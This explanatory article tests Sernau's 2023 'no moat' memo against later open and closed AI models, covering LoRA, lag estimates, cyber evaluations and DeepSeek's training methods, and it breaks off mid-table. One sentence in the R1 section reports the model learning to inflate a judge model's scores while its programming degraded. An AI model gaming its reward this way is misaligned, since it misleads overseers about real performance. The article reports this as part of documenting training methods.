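# How Luke Sernau's "no moat" thesis held up against later open and closed AI models

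## What did the memo predict, and on what evidence?

"We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" is an internal Google memo from spring 2023 by Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer. Sernau argued that while Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, focused on each other, both were losing ground to the loose community of researchers and hobbyists who build AI models in the open. He thought neither company had a lasting advantage over that community.

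Sernau posted the memo on an internal Google system in early April 2023, and colleagues shared it thousands of times, according to *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023), the Bloomberg story that named him. The memo's timeline runs to 15 April, so he either updated the text or posted it slightly later than Bloomberg reported. An anonymous person then shared it on a public Discord server, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis republished it on 4 May. In their introduction to the text, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) wrote that they had verified its authenticity and had changed only the formatting and some internal links. They added that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it. Sernau did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and Google did not comment on the content.

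### The terms

A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's business. The metaphor comes from the investor Warren Buffett, who stressed durability, so a lead of a few months does not count. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) lists some of the usual sources of a moat: low costs from large scale, patents, a high cost of entry, and a strong brand. A company without a technical lead can still have a moat if its brand or size is enough to keep customers. Sernau wrote mostly about technology and the cost of entry, and much less about the other sources.

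A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust in training until the model predicts text well. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Sernau called these models "open source", as many people do, though their developers often withhold the training data and code. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's app or programming interface, which lets the owner charge for it and set rules. The frontier means the most capable models publicly available at a given date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

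Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour, for example so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers made most of the chatbots that impressed Sernau by cheaply fine-tuning a model that somebody else had pretrained, often with some distillation.

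### How LoRA works

Sernau thought Google was neglecting one technique in particular: low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues of Microsoft introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Most of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices, that multiply the data passing through each layer. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of such a matrix, W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ frozen and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

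W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small, such as 4 or 8. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model, and only A and B change during training.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, B and A have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 entries each. That makes 65,536 numbers to train, one for every 256 in the original. The reduction is greater for wider matrices, and developers can leave some matrices unchanged. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix at rank 4 and cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On the models they tested, quality matched or exceeded that of full fine-tuning.

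Volunteers could easily share files that small separately from the original weights and so, Sernau argued, independently of the licence on those weights. He also called the updates "stackable", meaning that one person could add instruction-following and the next could add dialogue or tool use. Although each update has low rank, their sum can have a higher rank. But in the example above, it would take at least 512 separate rank-8 updates to add up to a change of full rank. Somebody also still has to supply the original weights, W₀, because LoRA reduces the cost of fine-tuning but not of pretraining.

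### Six weeks of evidence

The supplier was Meta, which announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. LLaMA comprised four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. By 3 March, according to Sernau, someone had leaked them. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 at less than a tenth of the size, and that the largest was competitive with Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The leak gave hobbyists a base model close to what the big companies had built for themselves. Within about two weeks, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had LLaMA running at a usable speed on a MacBook by storing each weight in four bits.

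Stanford's Alpaca followed on 13 March. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), the team distilled a closed model by having an OpenAI model generate 52,000 instructions with answers, for under $500, and then fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on them in three hours, for under $100. Sernau was more impressed that the programmer Eric Wang then repeated the training with LoRA, within hours, on a single consumer graphics card.

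Sernau adapted the memo's most striking chart from one by the team behind Vicuna, a chatbot built by researchers from several universities. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that the team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, at a cost of around $300. The team then used GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, to score answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. Willison's *Leaked Google document* (2023) describes the memo's chart, which puts LLaMA at 68% of ChatGPT's score, Alpaca at 76%, Vicuna at 92% and Google's own chatbot, Bard, at 93%. Sernau added labels putting Alpaca two weeks after LLaMA and Vicuna one week after Alpaca, but the Vicuna announcement is dated 30 March, seventeen days after Alpaca.

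This is weak evidence, and Sernau himself called the evaluation method "suspect". The Vicuna team described it as "fun and non-scientific", found GPT-4 a poor judge of coding and mathematics, and said that their model was not good at reasoning or mathematics. The scale is also generous, since LLaMA got 68% with no training in conversation. The $300 covered one day on eight processors, or 192 processor-hours. Meta had already paid for pretraining the underlying LLaMA model, which took 135,000 processor-hours, about 700 times as many.

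Two other projects used human raters instead. *Koala*, from Berkeley (Geng, Gudibande et al., 2023), fine-tuned LLaMA on dialogue from the web, and users rated the result at least as good as ChatGPT in over half of cases. Sernau put the training cost at $100 and conceded that ChatGPT kept a slight edge. Open Assistant, for which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated conversations, came closer still, with 48.3% of preferences against 51.7% for ChatGPT.

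According to Heise online's *OpenAssistant*, the Open Assistant figure is for a version built on Pythia-12B, an open model unrelated to LLaMA, and people may have liked it partly because it censored less than ChatGPT. A later version of the project's paper, *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), reports that the model behind ChatGPT scored 0.72 on HumanEval, a programming test, while a Pythia-based assistant scored 0.10. People chatting with two models can evidently split almost evenly between them even when one is far better at programming, which customers pay for.

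All of these chatbot comparisons measure open models against ChatGPT or Bard. GPT-4 appears in the memo only as the grader of Vicuna's answers, although OpenAI had released it on 14 March, a day after Alpaca. Sernau therefore had evidence only that open models were close to OpenAI's previous generation in casual conversation. Most of them were also built on LLaMA, whose licence ruled out commercial use. Sernau knew this and expected "truly open" models to take over. He pointed to a set that the chip company Cerebras had trained from scratch in March.

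Sernau also cited image generators as a precedent. Stable Diffusion, an open model, had attracted marketplaces, user interfaces and product integrations that OpenAI's DALL-E had not, and he judged that DALL-E had become increasingly irrelevant as a result. He wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the same would happen with language models.

### Six claims to test

The rest of the memo mostly lacks that caution. Six of its claims are definite enough to compare with later events, though some are conditional and none of the forecasts has a date.

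1. Open models will overtake OpenAI. They "can and will eventually eclipse them unless they change their stance". With "eventually" in the sentence, no lag at any particular date can refute it, although a lag that held steady or grew over several years would count heavily against it. The condition offers another way out, because OpenAI could release open-weight models of its own and so arguably change its stance.

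2. Quick, cheap work on small models beats giant models. "Giant models are slowing us down," Sernau wrote, and he recommended attention to models below 20 billion parameters. He was speaking of "the long run", so this has no deadline either. But it is a claim about method, and the way developers built the later open models can test it. If the ones that caught up were themselves huge and expensive to pretrain, Sernau was wrong here even if he was right about OpenAI.

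3. Technical knowledge does not stay inside a company. "We have no secret sauce." Researchers kept leaving Google for competitors, and Sernau assumed that those competitors knew everything Google knew, for as long as the departures continued. The thing to measure is how soon outsiders can reproduce a new method after a closed company has found it.

4. Customers will not pay. More exactly, "People will not pay for a restricted model" when free and unrestricted ones are "comparable in quality". Rising revenue at OpenAI or Google does not refute this by itself. The telling cases are those where an open model would do a customer's job equally well and the customer pays for the closed one anyway.

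5. Control over how people use a model "is a fiction", because anyone with an unsanctioned purpose can pick up a free model. Sernau put this in the present tense and without conditions, which makes it the easiest of the six to refute. One dangerous ability that closed models had and free ones lacked would be enough, for as long as the difference lasted.

6. Meta is "the one clear winner". Outsiders were improving its architecture for nothing, and it could put their improvements straight into its products. Sernau wanted Google to seek a similar position by publishing the weights of some small models, much as it had profited from giving away Chrome and Android. This too describes spring 2023, and the reasoning holds only while open developers go on building on Meta's models.

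### Hassabis's reply

On 10 July 2023 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI division, DeepMind, discussed the memo with Nilay Patel of The Verge in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (2023). Hassabis thought the memo was real and disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail. He argued mainly from the record of the two laboratories that Google had just merged under him, which he estimated had produced 80 to 90 percent of the past decade's breakthroughs behind modern AI. "I would bet on us," he said, to produce the next ones. When Patel asked whether that record was the moat, Hassabis said he did not really think about it in those terms.

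Sernau could have accepted most of this. He doubted that Google could keep its inventions to itself, which is a separate question from whether it could make them. Some of what Hassabis said supports this doubt. Hassabis mentioned with pride that Google had published the transformer, the design ChatGPT runs on. He also recalled that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had similarly capable language models when ChatGPT came out.

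The two men did disagree about controlling how models are used. Hassabis worried that bad actors who could never build a powerful system themselves could reconfigure one already in circulation. He said the problem had been "quite theoretical" so far but would become very important as systems grew more capable. Sernau thought withholding a model achieved nothing when a free one would serve the same purpose. Which of them was right depends on whether closed models can do things that free ones cannot, and for how long.

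## How far behind the closed frontier have open models been?

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones since 2023 and have not yet taken a lasting lead. Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about two to ten months. The estimates differ largely because they use different methods, and those differences matter for testing Sernau's first claim, that open models would eventually overtake OpenAI.

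### The main releases

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Meta's Llama 2 followed in July and fell short even of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper OpenAI model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, the firm that republished the memo, compared Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). They used four standard tests of the period, covering school mathematics, short programming tasks, trivia and multiple-choice questions. With the period's best result set to 100, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Llama 2 averaged 39.9. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, raised the best open score in December 2023, but no open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo on these tests until July 2024.

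In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared later releases on a single scale, the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a closed model with an equal or higher score was publicly available.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Closed model it matched | Lag | Measured by |
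|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | None; below GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | December 2023 | None; below GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | GPT-4o | 71 days | Raschka |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | GPT-4o, nearly | 4 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4o, within 1.4 points | 7 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
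| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1-preview | 130 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 27 July 2026 (planned date) | GPT-5.5 | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 4 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | Raschka |

Raschka gives several of these lags only in days. Subtracting them from the dates the open models' weights were released gives the release dates of GPT-4o (13 May 2024), o1-preview (12 September 2024) and GPT-5.5 (23 April 2026). OpenAI's o1-preview was its first reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Anthropic makes the Claude models.

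One row of the table can give several lags, depending on which dates are compared. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). It released the weights on Hugging Face 64 days after Fable 5.1 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and the lag stood at 93 days.

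### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

Researchers can record the 130 days between o1-preview and R1 under either model's release date. The backward-looking gap is recorded under R1's date and measures how old o1-preview was when R1 matched it in January 2025. The forward-looking gap is recorded under o1-preview's date and measures how long open developers needed to match what OpenAI had in September 2024.

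Only the backward-looking gap can show how far behind open models are now. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's scale and the best open model scored 337. The forward-looking gap for Fable 5.2 will remain unknown until an open model reaches 368. An average of forward-looking gaps that omits such unmatched models tends to be too short, because it leaves out the cases where open models are taking longest to catch up.

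This distinction explains most of the disagreement over Llama 3.1 405B. In November 2024 TIME reported on a study by Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, that compared hundreds of models released since 2018 by benchmark scores and computing power. Epoch found that the best open models were about a year behind and that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first GPT-4. Those 16 months are a forward-looking gap, counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, while Raschka's 71 days are a backward-looking gap, counted from Llama's release in July 2024 back to GPT-4o's. In October 2025 Epoch rated the same Llama model on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time of Llama's release, which amounts to no lag.

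The frontier had hardly moved in the meantime. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch combines from many benchmarks, GPT-4 had 126, GPT-4o 128.4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and Llama 3.1 405B 128. Only four points separate the best models of March 2023 and June 2024, so a small change in the tests can change the measured lag by a year. The 16 months are more informative for Sernau's thesis because they show roughly how long it took open models to match GPT-4. In Epoch's later figures, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score one point lower that Epoch treated as a statistical tie.

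The two lags for R1 differ for another reason. On Raschka's scale, R1 matched o1-preview on the day R1 was released. But R1 scored 12.1 points below o1 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for reasoning models, which include competition mathematics and very hard specialist questions. By their measure, open models closed that gap only with DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

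Estimates of the lag may differ partly because researchers mean different versions of o1. OpenAI released the full version in December 2024, and it scored 140.6 on Epoch's index in October 2025, compared with 134.6 for the preview. The updated R1, released five months after the full o1, scored 139.6, about level with it and well above the preview. Combining the full model's score with the preview's release date would give the longest lag.

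### Three months, four months or six

In October 2025, Epoch estimated how far open models had lagged behind closed ones since January 2023. For each score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that both had reached, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach it, counting statistical ties as matches. The lag averaged 3.5 months, which Epoch published as "around 3 months". The 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 months to 5.3.

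In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, so far that year. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Four months is slightly longer than the earlier estimate but well within its confidence interval. The daily method also raises the average because it counts the waiting time between open releases.

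Epoch's rule for deciding when an open model has matched a closed one is lenient. To allow for noise, Epoch recalculates all scores many times on resampled data and counts the open model as level if it wins at least 5% of the comparisons. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. Individual scores are also very uncertain. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, with an interval from 148 to 159 that extends above the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. The 151.6 score itself is above GPT-5 (August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), which puts K2.6 about five months behind. Six months is the better central estimate for early 2026.

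### Public and private tests

Published benchmarks probably overstate how well open models compare with closed ones. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, and copies of the questions can end up in the training data. Both can happen with closed models too, but Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do comparatively worse on private tests and gives this as a reason its estimate of the gap may be too low.

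DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, is the clearest example of how estimates of the lag differ. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart that uses another Artificial Analysis index, puts it 2.2 months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it performed like GPT-5 and lagged by about eight months.

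CAISI adapted a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and on CAISI's scale, 200 more points of ability triple the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800, so Opus had about three times the odds of succeeding at a given task, although the two had looked tied in DeepSeek's figures.

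In the individual results, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three sets of competition mathematics and was a point behind on GPQA-Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science. On two tests that CAISI describes as held out, it scored 46% against 63% on abstract puzzles and 44% against 60% on translating programs between programming languages. CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. But it weighted five fields equally, so mathematics, V4 Pro's best subject, counted for only a fifth. A list with more mathematics would have produced a shorter lag.

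Across a wider set of 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Both gaps had grown since R1. Neither range is precise, because some of the private tests are only partly private and some of the public scores come from the developers. But the difference between the two ranges is in the same direction as the one CAISI found.

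Poor hosting could exaggerate the gap. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro itself on cloud processors and, as a check, reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result. It still found a gap of eight months, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain most of it.

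CAISI (2026) later found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Cloutier and colleagues matched the same two models using different tests. The 2.2-month chart instead pairs GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which gives a lag of 3.4 months.

### Cyber skills

A combined score can also hide a large gap in one skill, and hacking ability is the best-measured example. In May 2026, Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, criticized such an index for combining too many separate strengths and weaknesses into one number.

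*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a summer 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and on simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the seven-month figure less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models.

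Those comparisons stop at closed models from February 2026. In April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and Kimi K3, released in July, did not match the best closed models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and ahead of Fable 5 in web-design coding. A week later the two governments' testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the best closed models did so on 20 on average. In the 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached 28.5. K3 did finish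 the attack once in ten attempts, and it beat GLM-5.2 on both tests.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open model for cyber skills, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in October 2026. The lag in cyber skills can differ from the general lag, partly because developers can choose to leave those skills out. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro. Epoch also found a longer lag than the general one, about seven months, at working out IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, a skill few developers can have trained for.

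### Is the lag growing or halving?

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. They divide the history into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras (agentic models carry out long tasks with tools) and use different tests for each. They then measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. Catching up took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agentic era, from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Kimi K2.6. Halving implies about 17 months for the first era, which ended when Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo.

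Three intervals are weak evidence for a law, and the authors chose the starting points afterwards. They start the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, although GPT-5.2, released less than three weeks later, scored higher on their own tests. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so if the era starts there, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, which is far from a halving.

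The closed companies also began releasing models more often. By SemiAnalysis's count, the average time between frontier releases fell from 120 days in the reasoning era to 51 in the agentic era. So although the open models' lag shrank from 8.5 months to 4.8, the number of closed releases it covered rose from about two to about three.

The finding that the gap has grown since R1 depends just as much on its starting point. R1 came out only four months after o1-preview, before the closed companies had had much time to build on the new method, so a trend measured from R1 starts when the gap was near a low. That analysis also predates Kimi K3. In the chart that matched V4 Pro with a two-month-old model, the gap is widest at DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and narrowest at V4 Pro sixteen months later.

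Open models came closer to the closed frontier between 2023 and early 2025, when the time they took to match a leading closed model fell from more than a year to between four and nine months. The evidence since then supports no firm trend. Most 2026 results fit a lag of about three months on public tests and six to eight months on harder or private ones. No comparable private tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro are available yet, and they could change these estimates. SemiAnalysis's composite score may put Kimi K3 above Fable 5, but the firm still prefers Fable for its daily work, partly because of the software around the model and partly because benchmarks are a poor proxy for real work.

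### Unreleased models

All of these estimates start from the day a closed company released a model, but the company has usually had the model for some time before that. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also consider the case in which Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. In that case, Amazon's Ergo would have reached Fable 5's level about nine and a half months after Anthropic did, instead of the 175 days in the table. Amazon must also have had Ergo for some time before publishing it, so the true gap is somewhat smaller.

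Closed companies may be waiting longer to release their best models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Nobody outside the companies can measure this lead, but it means that every published lag underestimates the gap between the laboratories themselves. If the closed companies held back their best models for a year, open models would appear to catch up even if they were falling further behind.

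### Have open models overtaken OpenAI?

An open developer briefly passed OpenAI on one index, which is the closest Sernau's prediction has come to being true. Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index when it came out on 23 October 2026, against 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. According to Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the index combines ten tests, which cover office work, programming, physics and factual knowledge, among other subjects. However, the model's weights were still private that day, and on Raschka's scale, which comes from the same firm, K3.1 Pro only equalled a closed model from early September.

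Sernau's prediction was conditional on OpenAI not changing its stance, and OpenAI later changed it a little. On 5 August 2025 it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on Epoch's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150, without releasing its weights.

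## Did open models catch up by the cheap methods the memo described?

Open models mostly did not catch up by the cheap methods the memo described. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open models came close to OpenAI's in early 2025, pretrained a model more than thirty times the size Sernau recommended. Cheap fine-tuning and distillation greatly improved strong base models but did not replace pretraining. Sernau was closer to right about secrecy, since several other companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI.

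### Imitating ChatGPT

A Berkeley team tested the memo's main evidence within weeks of the leak. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) cited the memo as an example of the growing belief that closed models would soon have no advantage. Seven of the paper's eight authors had just built Koala, one of the chatbots Sernau cited.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" tested three base models fine-tuned on answers written by ChatGPT: GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the two smallest versions of LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. Most of the answers came from conversations that users had posted online. The researchers varied the amount of imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (words and word fragments) to compare the effect of more data with that of a larger base model.

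In a blind comparison with ChatGPT, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal or better. Standard tests gave a very different result. Training on general ChatGPT conversations lowered both LLaMA models' scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
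| 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. General imitation did not improve the models' scores in programming or academic subjects either.

The raters were impressed by style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81% of the time. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explain how two learning algorithms differ, using an overview, a list and a summary, but the imitation model's explanation is completely wrong. The team left programming questions out of the human comparison because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. That weakens the memo's chart, which relied on GPT-4's ratings of Vicuna, a model trained on the same kind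 of conversations.

Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model, but adding imitation data raised them little or not at all. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use them. On this view, a company whose only asset is a private fine-tuning dataset is easy to imitate, but one with a better base model can keep its advantage.

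Narrow imitation did work, as training on the 6,000 factual questions closed most of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter model's score and ChatGPT's. The paper covered only simple methods on small models, and it suggested that broad imitation might succeed with far more data or a better base model, both of which DeepSeek later had.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and run only a few at a time. For each token, the model gives every expert *i* a score

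sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)

where u is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, eᵢ is a similar list that the model has learned for the expert, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model runs the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. It also runs some shared experts on every token.

Such models train badly if a few experts process most of the input. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to the score used to choose each expert, and lowered it after each training step if the expert was overloaded. The company also saved time and memory by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

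DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors, in less than two months. Pretraining took 2,664,000 processor-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and the remaining training took 5,000. The famous cost figure is the total multiplied by an assumed rental price:

2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek stated that this figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also leaves out wages. The excluded research and experiments probably cost a lot. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

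The partial figure alone is nearly 19,000 times the $300 the Vicuna team spent. V3 also counts heavily against Sernau's advice to concentrate on models below 20 billion parameters, because even the 37 billion it uses for each token are well above that limit.

But Sernau's complaint that "giant models are slowing us down" was partly about how quickly researchers can try out ideas, and DeepSeek's practice supports him on that point. Before training its reasoning model R1, the company experimented on a model with about 30 billion parameters, and it compared training algorithms on one with 16 billion. It then applied the results to a giant model.

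### R1 and checkable answers

R1 began with a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a first version, R1-Zero, directly from V3's base model without any human examples of reasoning. The model worked on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a computer could check. It earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

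For each question the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compared each answer's reward rᵢ with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far each step can change the model. GRPO saves a good deal of memory and computation because, unlike the usual alternative, it doesn't need a second model of similar size to predict rewards.

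R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer as training went on, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

The method needs a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. For writing and general helpfulness, it used another model to score the answers, but after too much of this training R1 learned to get higher scores from that model while its programming got worse. DeepSeek therefore limited this training to the last 400 steps.

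R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model and alternated fine-tuning on selected examples with more reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 did best against OpenAI's o1 in subjects where a computer can check the answers. It scored 79.8% on the AIME math exam, against 79.2% for o1. It did worse on graduate-level science, with 71.5% against 75.7%, and much worse on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, with 30.1% against 47.0%.

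The reasoning training took 147,000 processor-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price. That is about a nineteenth of the cost of V3, the base model, which DeepSeek had already paid for. Vicuna had likewise depended on an existing base model, LLaMA. *DeepSeek-R1* credits the base model with much of the potential for reasoning. According to the paper, developers need hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power to bring out that potential.

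### Could LoRA have done the same?

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI developer Thinking Machines in September 2025, tested the technique that Sernau thought Google was neglecting. It compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA worked just as well on the small and medium-sized datasets that developers typically use after pretraining. It learned less efficiently once a dataset held more information than the added matrices could store. Earlier research had found that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets like those used in pretraining, so it gave volunteers no way to build a new base model.

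In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the rewards contain. If an answer is graded only as right or wrong, the model gets about one bit from it, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long. R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers would have supplied about 5.3 million bits. A rank-1 LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million trainable parameters, and one for a model as large as V3 would have many more.

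The company therefore predicted that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's training. If so, Sernau was right that a small, cheap add-on can greatly change a model. But developers would still have to pay to generate millions of long answers with a large model.

### Small models taught by large ones

DeepSeek also used R1 to improve much smaller models. It fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1-style reasoning that led to a correct answer. Epoch AI lists the results for the Qwen models.

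| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
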